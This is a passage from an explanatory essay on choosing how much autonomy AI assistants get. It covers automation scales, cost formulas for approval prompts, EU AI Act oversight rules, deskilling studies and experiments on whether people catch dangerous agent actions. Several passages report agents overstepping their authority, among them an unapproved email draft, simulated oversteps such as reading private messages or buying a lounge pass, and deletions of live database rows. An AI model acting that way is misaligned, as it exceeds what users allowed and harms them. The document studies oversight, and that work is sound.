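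Mutlu's example of level 6 is autocorrect, which changes a word and gives the writer a moment to undo it. In the original scale, though, the veto comes before the action. The difference hardly matters for a word on a screen, but it matters a lot for an invitation. A ten-minute delay before sending can let the user correct a wrong time in time to keep the colleague from seeing it, whereas undoing the invitation afterwards means sending the colleague a second message.

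Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the scale's ten descriptions more seriously than expected. One weakness of the scale is that it treats more automation as less human control. A user who has written detailed rules for an assistant at level 7 may have more control over their calendar than one who approves vague proposals at level 5.

### A separate level for each function

Parasuraman and colleagues divided a task into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Mutlu rates Google Maps at 8 or 9 for gathering traffic data and working out routes. The decision is rated 4 because the driver picks the route, and the action 1 or 2 because the driver drives. Raising the last two levels would turn it into a self-driving car. A scheduling assistant could read mail at level 8, look for clashes at level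 7, suggest a time at level 4 and send the invitation at level 5.

The designer picks a function and a provisional level of automation for it, then considers how that level would affect the person. Parasuraman and colleagues list four things to check: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. If the level passes, the designer checks how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be. If the level fails at either stage, the designer tries another.

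The order matters because reliable software can still fail the first check. An assistant might move meetings correctly 99 per cent of the time and still leave its user unsure where they have to be on Thursday.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, agree with an earlier critique by Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in such systems and often fail to predict what happens there. They want researchers to spend less time on constrained, artificial situations and more on the problems that designers of real systems face. Their criticism is a good reason not to use the scale to forecast performance. It is less of a problem for the procedure, which designers use to identify what to check before finding the answers themselves.

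### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, three researchers at the University of Washington define each level by what the user does rather than what the system does. They imagine a user at each level asking the same agent, with the same model and tools, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| The user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
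|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on demand | Plan and direct all the work |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of it | Edit anything and take over any step |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
| Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approve, refuse or supply a password |
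| Observer | Does everything | Read the log or shut the agent down |

The agent asks a user in the consultant role what the report should look like, but asks a user in the approver role to say yes or no to a format it has already picked.

Because the model and tools never change in this example, the researchers conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They are right that a better model doesn't oblige a team to give it more freedom, since the team can make any agent ask before it acts. But capability still limits autonomy, because a weak agent can work alone only on simple, well-defined tasks.

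The researchers' own proposal for measuring autonomy blurs the distinction. A tester first runs the agent without a user, then gradually adds help until the agent succeeds often enough. Its autonomy level depends on how much help it needed. An agent that stops because its developer told it to wait for approval could therefore get the same rating as one that can't finish the job.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, also doubt that designers can set autonomy in isolation. When an agent works alone, people have fewer chances to correct it, so the designer has to limit it to actions it performs reliably. Safin and Balta would let an agent run almost unsupervised if it can only read, but would have a person trigger each step if it can change official records.

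### Choosing by risk and complexity

*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) bases the AI's role mainly on a task's risk and complexity. The AI works autonomously on simple, low-risk tasks. On complex tasks with little at stake, such as brainstorming, it assists a person as a partner. On complex, high-risk tasks, it takes an "adversarial" role, in which a person leads and the AI looks for flaws in their reasoning. The AI may partly automate simple but dangerous tasks, such as dispensing medication, under strict supervision.

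The adversarial role has no obvious place on the other scales, and it would suit a scheduling assistant. If the user is about to cancel a client meeting, the assistant could point out that they have already postponed it twice.

The evidence for giving people more control as risk rises is mixed. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others, which Afroogh and colleagues cite, the effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which did better alone. The combination beat people by 0.46 standard deviations when people did better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI did. Adding a person to a high-risk task that AI does better may therefore lower average performance. Afroogh and colleagues reply that people can still catch rare, very costly errors. That may well be true, but showing it requires data on those errors, which average scores don't provide.

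Their framework also rules out people ever working entirely without AI, which goes further than their evidence. In a study they cite, by Dai and Singh on AI in medical care, the best policy for patients of intermediate risk was sometimes to leave AI out.

### The scheduling assistant, step by step

Mutlu recommends choosing the level of automation based on how serious an error would be, whether the user can undo it, how often the task comes up, and the system's confidence. Mutlu uses "confidence" to mean how often the system is right in general. A designer who fixes the mode in advance needs to know that overall accuracy, but doesn't need the system to identify which of its answers are wrong.

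The figures below are illustrative. Costs include everyone's time, and the ten hours in the last row stand for the work of repairing a client relationship.

| Step | Cost of an error | Reversibility | Frequency | Error rate | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | 1 minute | Full, if a later step catches the mistake | 60 a day | 2% | Agentive |
| Draft a message | 30 seconds | Full, until someone sends it | 10 a day | 10% | Assistance |
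| Send an invitation | 20 minutes | Partial, because people have seen it | 5 a day | 3% | Agentive, with an approval prompt |
| Cancel a client meeting | 10 hours | Poor | 1 a month | 3% | Assistance |

An approval prompt is worth showing if it saves more time than it takes:

$$e \times d \times C > r$$

Here $e$ is the error rate, $d$ is the share of errors the user catches at the prompt, $C$ is the cost of an error, and $r$ is the time the user spends on the prompt. Horvitz's threshold uses the same reasoning, but here the designer applies it once to a whole class of actions. If users catch 80 per cent of errors and spend ten seconds on each prompt, a prompt saves an average of about 1 second for reading a message, 2 seconds for drafting one, 29 seconds for sending an invitation and over 14 minutes for cancelling a client meeting. The assistant should read and draft without asking, because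 those prompts save less time than they take, and ask about the other two.

The user should handle the cancellation themselves, with the assistant drafting the note. If that takes two minutes, it takes 110 seconds longer than a prompt, but it avoids the fifth of errors that a prompt would miss. Assuming the user makes no such errors by hand, this saves 0.03 × 0.2 × 10 hours, or 216 seconds, on average. For an ordinary invitation, the same extra care would save only 7 seconds.

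Frequency doesn't appear in the formula, because a task that comes up twice as often doubles both the time spent on prompts and the time they save. It still matters indirectly, since users who get sixty prompts a day would read each one less carefully, which lowers $d$. And if an action happens only once a month, the designer has little evidence about $e$.

The rows also depend on one another. A misread date takes only a minute to fix because the user will probably notice it when approving the invitation. If the designer removed the approval prompt, reading errors would do much more harm.

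### Making the rules hold

A rule works only if it is enforced, as Claude's unapproved email draft in Michael and Roesner's walkthrough showed. Safin and Balta recommend building limits into the tools, which they call tool fencing. The assistant's mail tool could block any message to someone outside the company unless there is a record of the user's approval, even if the model had inferred permission from the request.

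A designer can also change the action instead of the mode. Safin and Balta point out that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who authorised it. They suggest having the agent write to a provisional record, which becomes final only when someone confirms it. For a calendar, this could be a hold on Friday at ten that the colleague can't see yet. The assistant could place such holds freely, because a wrong one does almost no harm.

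Judging what counts as reversible takes some care. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, an agent sorts a public body's incoming documents and emails each to the right department. They class the email as reversible, since the staff who receive a misdirected document can correct the error. A client who receives a cancellation by mistake can't correct it as easily.

Companies already sell AI products that require a person to act at fixed points. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich, 2025) examines customer-service software from Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow. In one Salesforce product, the AI writes a reply and an employee has to review it before it goes out. Wulf and colleagues distinguish this compulsory step from arrangements in which the AI decides when to ask for help. They worked from the companies' public material, so their study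 can't show which arrangement works better.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act also makes companies plan human oversight in advance for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must identify the oversight measures before putting it on the market. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

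Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risk, autonomy and context but doesn't prescribe a mode, so some high-risk systems could act without approval each time. The article sets a fixed checkpoint only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation using the system acts on it. It allows exceptions even to this rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

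These rules don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) for high-risk AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, says late technical standards made compliance harder than expected. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated research note.

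Most scheduling assistants will fall outside these rules. Annex III covers fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An assistant that chose which job applicants to interview could therefore be high-risk. Adding a human approver wouldn't by itself change that under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Another firm, Freshfields, notes an exception for narrow procedural tasks, which might cover an assistant that only books times for applicants a recruiter has already picked.

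### Rules that go out of date

A rule that suits this year's model may be too strict for next year's. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measured length by the time a skilled person would need, and most of the tasks involved software.

The table gives a rough idea of what such progress would mean. Suppose an agent makes mistakes at a constant rate per hour of work, so that each doubling halves its error rate on a short task. The prompt before an invitation stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below about 1 per cent, which would take five and a half months starting from 3 per cent. Prompting before cancelling a client meeting would become better than leaving the user to cancel by hand in less than four months, but it would take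 nearly two years before the assistant should cancel without asking.

These dates are probably too early. Many scheduling errors come from not knowing what the user wants or has authorised, and better performance on software tasks may do little to prevent them. In the authorisation tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, more reasoning barely reduced overstepping. Still, the calculation shows that rules go out of date at very different speeds, even when they cover the same action. The rule that users cancel client meetings by hand is the first to go out of date, and the rule that the assistant asks before cancelling one is the last.

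### One task, different stakes

The table also assumes that each kind of error wastes the same amount of time for every user. For someone in a small team, a wrong invitation might waste 5 minutes, and a ten-second prompt would save only 7 seconds on average. For someone who coordinates surgical teams, it might waste two hours, and the prompt would save nearly 3 minutes. A designer who has to choose one rule for both should make the system ask, because a needless prompt wastes a net 3 seconds, while leaving out a needed one wastes far more. A better solution is to treat the designer's rule as an upper limit on autonomy for risky actions and let users adjust the rest, much as Meta does when it makes Muse ask before every purchase.

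Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, define an AI system's level of autonomy as a function of the task, the context and the way people and AI are working together, not as a fixed property of the system. The same agent could therefore have less authority in a regulated project than in a prototype. They illustrate this with one requirements-analysis tool, but don't test whether it improves anyone's work.

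Their view conflicts less with fixed rules than it seems to, because a designer can write such a function before release. The rule for invitations could depend on whether a recipient works elsewhere, how many people are invited, and whether the meeting is within 24 hours. Software can check all of these without estimating anything, and the user can still predict the result. But no rule can detect some differences in stakes. For example, someone who has an interview with another employer may well have entered it in their work calendar as "dentist".

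### Revising the rules at release

Defenders of fixed modes can accept that rules become outdated. Developers can revise the rules when they release a new version, using evidence from the previous one, and leave them unchanged between releases. Users then have to learn about changes only at known times, and someone has to approve each change.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a formal version of this. An outside body would test an agent and issue a certificate stating the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. The certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and setting. The developer would have to apply again after changing any of these, although a minor update could go through faster.

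The difficulty is getting enough evidence before the next change. As a rule of thumb, if an assistant has handled $n$ cases without an error, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below $3/n$. To show that invitations no longer need a prompt, the designer would need about 290 correct ones in a row. At five a day, a single user would supply these in 12 working weeks, since the prompts themselves record what the assistant would have sent and whether the user changed it. (Users who approve without reading would make it look better than it is.)

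The designer would need more than 8,600 correct cases before letting the assistant cancel client meetings without asking. If each user cancels one meeting a month, 2,400 users would produce that many cases in 3.6 months, and the count would restart with a new model. A large company could collect them, but a small one might have to keep the confirmation prompt long after its assistant had become reliable enough to work without it.

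Safin and Balta describe a rule that did change on evidence. In the project that sorted a public body's documents, an expert could be required to approve every email before it went out. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers left this step out of the deployed version. Instead, the system sends a document to an expert when its confidence falls below a threshold. Safin and Balta give no error rates for either arrangement, so it is hard to say whether the change came at the right time.

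## The case for assistance as the default, to keep people skilled

A rule based on how serious an error would be doesn't account for changes in the user's abilities. Someone whose calendar assistant has arranged every meeting for two years may have become worse at arranging them, and perhaps at noticing when the assistant does it badly. This slow loss of skill is the main reason to make assistance the default, and it is the main subject of Noessel's *Designing Assistant Technology*.

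### Google Maps and the simulated commute

Noessel learned to drive in Houston with a thick book of street maps. Looking up routes was so much trouble that it was worth memorising the roads, and Noessel learned the main ones in about six months. After ten years in San Francisco, a far smaller city, Noessel still knew the roads less well. Noessel suspects this was mostly because Google Maps gave such good directions that there was no reason to learn the way, though age and less driving may also explain some of the difference.

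Noessel still considers the app very well designed by the usual standard of ease of use. But ease of use concerns whether people can finish today's task, so a product can be easy to use while its users become dependent on it.

At IBM, Noessel and a small team tried to measure the effect. About a dozen employees took a simulated drive across Seattle once a day for a working week, choosing a direction at each of 12 points. For the first four days, a picture of a phone displayed the route. On the fifth, the team told them that the phone was broken and they would have to drive from memory. The employees took 48 per cent longer over each decision than on the day before.

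Noessel concludes that the map hadn't helped participants learn the route at all, which goes too far. Recalling a turn usually takes longer than reading it off a screen, even for someone who knows the way, and nobody in the study practised without a map. The figure is also uncertain. The chapter gives average times of 02:57 and 04:02, which is an increase of 37 per cent if those are minutes and seconds, or 56 per cent if they are seconds and hundredths. Noessel acknowledges good reasons to be sceptical of the figure and hopes someone will do better research.

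Noessel's 2025 conference talk *Over-reliance and deskilling* described a second experiment, which tested a remedy. Another 15 people used the ordinary map for two days. For the next two days, the phone gave only the next goal, such as a particular motorway, and warned them after they made a choice that would slow them down or take them the wrong way. On the fifth day they had no phone, and they made decisions 19 per cent faster than on the fourth.

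The two percentages have different baselines, because the second group was already choosing its own turns on the fourth day and had less help to lose. Comparing the groups' times on the fifth day would be fairer, but the talk gives only percentages. Still, both maps are assistants, so putting a product in assistance mode doesn't by itself keep people skilled.

*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) argues that designers should focus on which parts of an activity they leave to the person, rather than on how much help they provide. It cites a trial in which students with an AI tutor learned more, in less time, than students in an active-learning class. The tutor's designers made sure students did the reasoning steps themselves. Similarly, a scheduling assistant could let the user pick an hour, then point out if that choice leaves no time to travel.

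### Human Goes First

Researchers at IBM were not persuaded that losing skills to AI mattered. They said AI systems are available about 99.99 per cent of the time, and people can get a coffee during outages. Noessel answered that people also need their skills while the AI is running, to notice when it is wrong. Following an AI's advice when it is wrong is called overreliance.

Noessel's team applied this to IBM Maximo, software that helps cities maintain bridges and tunnels. A drone photographs a bridge, an AI model marks possible defects, and an engineer confirms or rejects them. If the engineer accepts a false alarm, a repair crew wastes a trip. If the model misses a crack and the engineer has stopped looking for cracks, people who use the bridge may be in danger. The team's remedy, "Human Goes First", works like this:

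1. Now and then, the software hides the model's findings and asks the engineer to inspect the photographs first. A busy engineer can postpone this, but only so many times.
2. The engineer outlines each defect, names its type and says how confident they are.
3. The model examines the same photographs in the background.
4. The software compares the two sets of findings. Defects that only the engineer found become material for improving the model.
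5. For defects that only the model found, the engineer gets a short lesson with a reminder of the principles, some examples and a quiz.

This was a speculative design, and Noessel reports interest from colleagues at IBM but no trial. Its weak point is the last step, which assumes that the model was right. If the model mistook a shadow for a crack, the engineer would learn to make the same mistake. Basing lessons on confirmed defects, such as those a repair crew found on site, would be safer.

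A scheduling assistant could apply the pattern by occasionally asking the user which of two clashing meetings should move before showing its own choice. The user is nearly always right about that, so the exercise would mostly teach the assistant rather than the user. The answers would also provide a random sample of users' wishes for checking the assistant's confidence.

### Making people think before they accept

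Human Goes First is one of several *cognitive forcing functions*, techniques that interrupt quick, habitual judgement at the moment of a decision. Doctors use some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on people receiving AI advice. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI offered suggestions but misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time.

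In the ordinary designs, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

| Result | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

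The forcing designs reduced the loss of accuracy caused by bad advice by a little under half. They made no significant difference to performance over all the questions, and none of the three was significantly better than the others, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to simply waiting. It supports forcing functions as a way to reduce overreliance, but because it didn't test people without the AI afterwards, it provides little evidence about whether they preserve skill.

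The paper is also the usual source for the claim that the most effective designs are the least popular, and a chapter title in Noessel's book describes forcing functions as "Universally Disliked, Incredibly Useful". The evidence that people dislike them is weaker than the title suggests. People rated whether they would like to use the system often on a five-point scale, giving the forcing designs 3.62 and the ordinary ones 3.78, a difference that could easily be chance. The claim depends mainly on a correlation. When the AI was wrong, performance was better where people liked and trusted the system less. That may partly be because people who trust an AI are more likely to follow it.

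People who enjoy effortful thinking liked the forcing designs significantly less, although they gained the most from them. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest forcing designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the final decision. For example, a scheduling assistant might hold back its suggestion for an important client meeting but never for a coffee.

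### Doctors who used AI and then worked without it

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Budzyń and others published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. The study measured the doctors' adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the rate was 28.4 per cent across 795 examinations in the three months before the system arrived. In the three months after, it was 22.4 per cent across the 648 examinations they did without the system, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

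According to The Hospitalist, once the AI system was in place, chance determined which patients were examined with it, so the doctors weren't saving the harder cases for unassisted work. But patients weren't randomly assigned to the periods before and after the system was introduced, so the two groups may have differed.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the percentage of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before using AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without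 it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no better than their starting rate.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore fade once the AI is gone. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to depend on the system, since it didn't raise their detection rate while it was on. A real loss is also possible, because the trial's confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of roughly five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. A lasting loss looks less likely than it did in 2025, but even a temporary one would harm patients in a clinic that uses AI for only some examinations.

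### Programmers who learned with AI

*Process-Constituted Intelligence* mentions a related worry in medical education, "never-skilling", in which trainees who rely on AI from the start never acquire the skills that experienced doctors risk losing.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. A randomly chosen half had access to a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

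The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). It was not significantly faster, although all its members finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not. The score gap was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI got better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise AI-written code without writing any, since supervision is largely a matter of finding errors.

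Screen recordings showed that people used the same assistant in very different ways:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
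| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so curiosity may explain why some programmers asked more questions and learned more. But the top group and the people who had the assistant write everything began in nearly the same way, and only the top group then tried to understand the code. The table also shows that doing some of the work yourself isn't enough. The people in the last row wrote code but let the assistant solve their problems, and they were the slowest and learned the least.

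The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial didn't measure how much either group remembered a month later. GPT-4o is also an old model, and programmers now often use agents that write and run code. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, because people no longer have to think about the problem to compose a question.

Programming contests provide some longer-term evidence. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. A practice pattern that the paper links to AI use was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those also on the rosters of two elite competitions. The paper proposes that contests without AI select for people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. The data are observational, so the elite users may simply have been better at learning.

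### Whether a person and an AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), the meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone mentioned earlier, found that people with AI usually don't outperform AI alone, which makes keeping people skilled a harder choice. Across its 370 results, people with AI outperformed people without it by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

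The shortfall was 0.27 in tasks that involved choosing among options, while creation tasks showed a gain of 0.19. Only 34 of the results came from creation tasks and the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. This mildly supports having a scheduling assistant draft messages together with the user, and being more cautious about having the two decide jointly which meeting to move.

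Two experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss show why the combination sometimes fails. Both used an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, assistance depends on the user's skill. A user who has lost that skill would make the system perform worse by interfering, so it would be better either to keep that user in practice or to let the system act alone. The experiments compare different tasks, though, rather than the same people before and after they lost a skill.

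In more than 95 per cent of the combinations in the meta-analysis, the AI gave advice and the person made the final choice. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task. Their average result was positive (0.22) but far from certain. The finding therefore applies to one common form of assistance and doesn't rule out others.

The experiments also date from before July 2023. AI has improved so much since then that many more tasks are probably like the hotel reviews, where the person lowers accuracy. In face matching, for example, people with AI help never beat the AI alone in the earlier studies that *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviewed.

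Newer work gives more reason to hope that better design could help. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When people got AI explanations without this feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people got both explanations and feedback, the pair did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range for the second figure includes zero. No experiment had assigned feedback at random, so something else may explain the better results.

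A person's judgement can also add accuracy if it is independent of the AI's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than either alone because the two made different kinds of mistakes. Human Goes First happens to produce independent answers. The software could combine the engineer's answer with the AI's instead of asking the engineer to choose between them, weighting each by how well its source has judged that kind of defect before.

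### Skills people can afford to lose

Noessel accepts that losing a skill is often a good trade. Farming made getting food safer and more dependable, and hardly anyone now knows where and when to pick wild berries. Noessel thinks cognitive work is different because people use it to judge whether something is correct and whether they should do it at all. Deciding which client to disappoint requires that kind of judgment, but finding an hour when six people are free requires much less of it. Treating all mental work as worth preserving would make products slower for little benefit.

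Making assistance the default would also impose its drawbacks on everyone. In the hotel-review experiment, keeping the person involved lowered accuracy by four percentage points. Buçinca and colleagues warn that people may leave a product that makes them think for one that doesn't. For creative work, Andersson and Elmqvist suggest avoiding this by making the effort part of the task. In Loom, their prototype for writing fiction, AI characters talk among themselves and tend to settle their conflicts too soon, so the author has to keep creating new ones. Scheduling offers less opportunity for this, since few people want managing their calendar to be a more interesting challenge.

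Skill can also matter to workers for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. Noessel draws on recent histories of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. According to these histories, the Luddites were resisting the loss of their expertise and the bargaining power it gave them. A worker today may likewise want to keep a skill that an employer no longer needs, which is a good reason to let people choose assistance but a poor reason to make everybody practise.

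### When a skill has to be kept

A more selective rule is to keep a skill if the user will ever have to take over the task or judge the result. Otherwise, the product can do the task alone and the user can lose the skill. The user doesn't have to judge a result that software can check, such as whether an hour in a calendar is free. A user who does have to judge the result may need only part of the skill. Shen and Tamkin expect that, as AI tools spread, remembering the exact form of a command will matter less, but people will still need to read code and find errors. However, their result on debugging suggests that people learn to find errors partly by making them.

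How much practice is worthwhile depends on what the skill saves. In the earlier scheduling example, the user approves five invitations a day, 3 per cent of them are wrong, and each mistake that gets through costs 20 minutes. Suppose regular practice raises the share of mistakes the user catches from 60 to 80 per cent. Over 100 invitations a month, this saves:

$$100 \times 0.03 \times 0.2 \times 20 = 12 \text{ minutes}$$

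A few Human Goes First exercises would fit into 12 minutes, but a weekly training session would not. If each mistake wasted two hours, as it might for someone who coordinates surgical teams, up to 72 minutes of practice a month would be worthwhile. The improvement from 60 to 80 per cent is a guess, and a product team would have to measure it by comparing users who practise with users who don't.

Keeping a skill also matters more when people would have little time to relearn it. Someone with a day to take over a calendar can relearn how to find a free hour, but a doctor can't stop in the middle of an examination to relearn what an adenoma looks like. An organisation may need only a few people with the skill, provided they are the ones who check the work.

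Under the rule, a product should start by assisting beginners, even if it already acts alone for experts. An experienced office manager can let the product arrange the directors' meetings and still recognise a bad arrangement. A trainee who will one day supervise it hasn't yet learned what a bad arrangement looks like.

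## Whether human approval catches mistakes, and the case for an automated reviewer

Someone who knows what a bad arrangement looks like still has to notice it in time, and in many products the only chance is at an approval prompt. The earlier calculation for the scheduling assistant assumed that users catch 80 per cent of wrong invitations there. Several recent studies have measured how often people stop a bad action or find a fault in an agent's work, and all the rates they found were below 80 per cent.

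### Habituation and complacency

People ignored computer warnings long before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on designing approval prompts, summarises research from around 2010 which found that few users read or understood the permissions an app requested at installation, that people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked familiar, and that how well a warning worked depended heavily on its design. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that people can also pay less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly, an effect called habituation.

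Research on automation found a related problem, complacency. People check a reliable machine less, so they are less likely to notice when it fails. They also monitor it less closely when they are busy with something else, as Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Approval prompts are vulnerable to both problems because they look alike, nearly always concern harmless actions and often arrive while the user is doing other work.

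An agent's approval prompt may also lack the information a person needs to judge the action. For example, "Send invitation for Friday at ten" doesn't show whether the invited colleague has already refused that time.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of prompts for individual actions, as mentioned earlier, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents, according to data Anthropic published in August 2026. The contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that people think harder about plans. Most commands are harmless, so a careful person would approve most of them too. Plans also give people more to disagree with. Someone who sends back two drafts and accepts the third has rejected two-thirds of the plans they saw, perhaps without spotting any danger.

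Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study to measure whether people notice dangerous commands. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured.

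They stopped the command 13.6 per cent of the time, while the automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The published totals imply this overlap:

| | Reviewer blocked the command | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone. At their usual rate, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands the reviewer missed, so these commands were probably harder for people to recognise too.

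Fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The rate rose to about 95 per cent after 50 or more prompts, as it would if they were habituating. Showing fewer prompts would probably help, but it wouldn't by itself make approval a reliable check.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they weren't working on their own projects, and they may not have known which commands were unusual for the project. A developer who sees the name of their own database in a deletion command might well stop. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its product can safely interrupt people less. Even so, the gap is so large that ordinary users are unlikely to catch anything close to 80 per cent.

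A lower catch rate changes the earlier calculation for invitations, in which 3 per cent were wrong and each mistake cost 20 minutes. If users catch 13.6 per cent of mistakes, a prompt saves an average of:

$$0.03 \times 0.136 \times 1200 \approx 5 \text{ seconds}$$

The prompt takes ten seconds, which is more than it saves, so it would be worthwhile only if users caught more than 28 per cent of mistakes. A prompt before cancelling a client meeting would still save nearly two and a half minutes, because a mistake there wastes ten hours.

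### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated reviewer.

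This is weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody assigned users to a mode at random. The company advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so people who approve by hand may more often work on systems where a mistake does serious harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems had flagged 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of automated ones, serious harm would have been slightly more common with the reviewer (0.072 per cent of all sessions) than with manual approval (0.063 per cent).

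### Independent studies of human approval

People did much better in an experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

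One group approved or refused every action and stopped 59.6 per cent of these oversteps. A second group stopped 53.9 per cent. In that group, a model let eight of the 18 requested actions through and passed the other ten to the person. Those ten included all seven oversteps, so a person had approved every overstep that got through.

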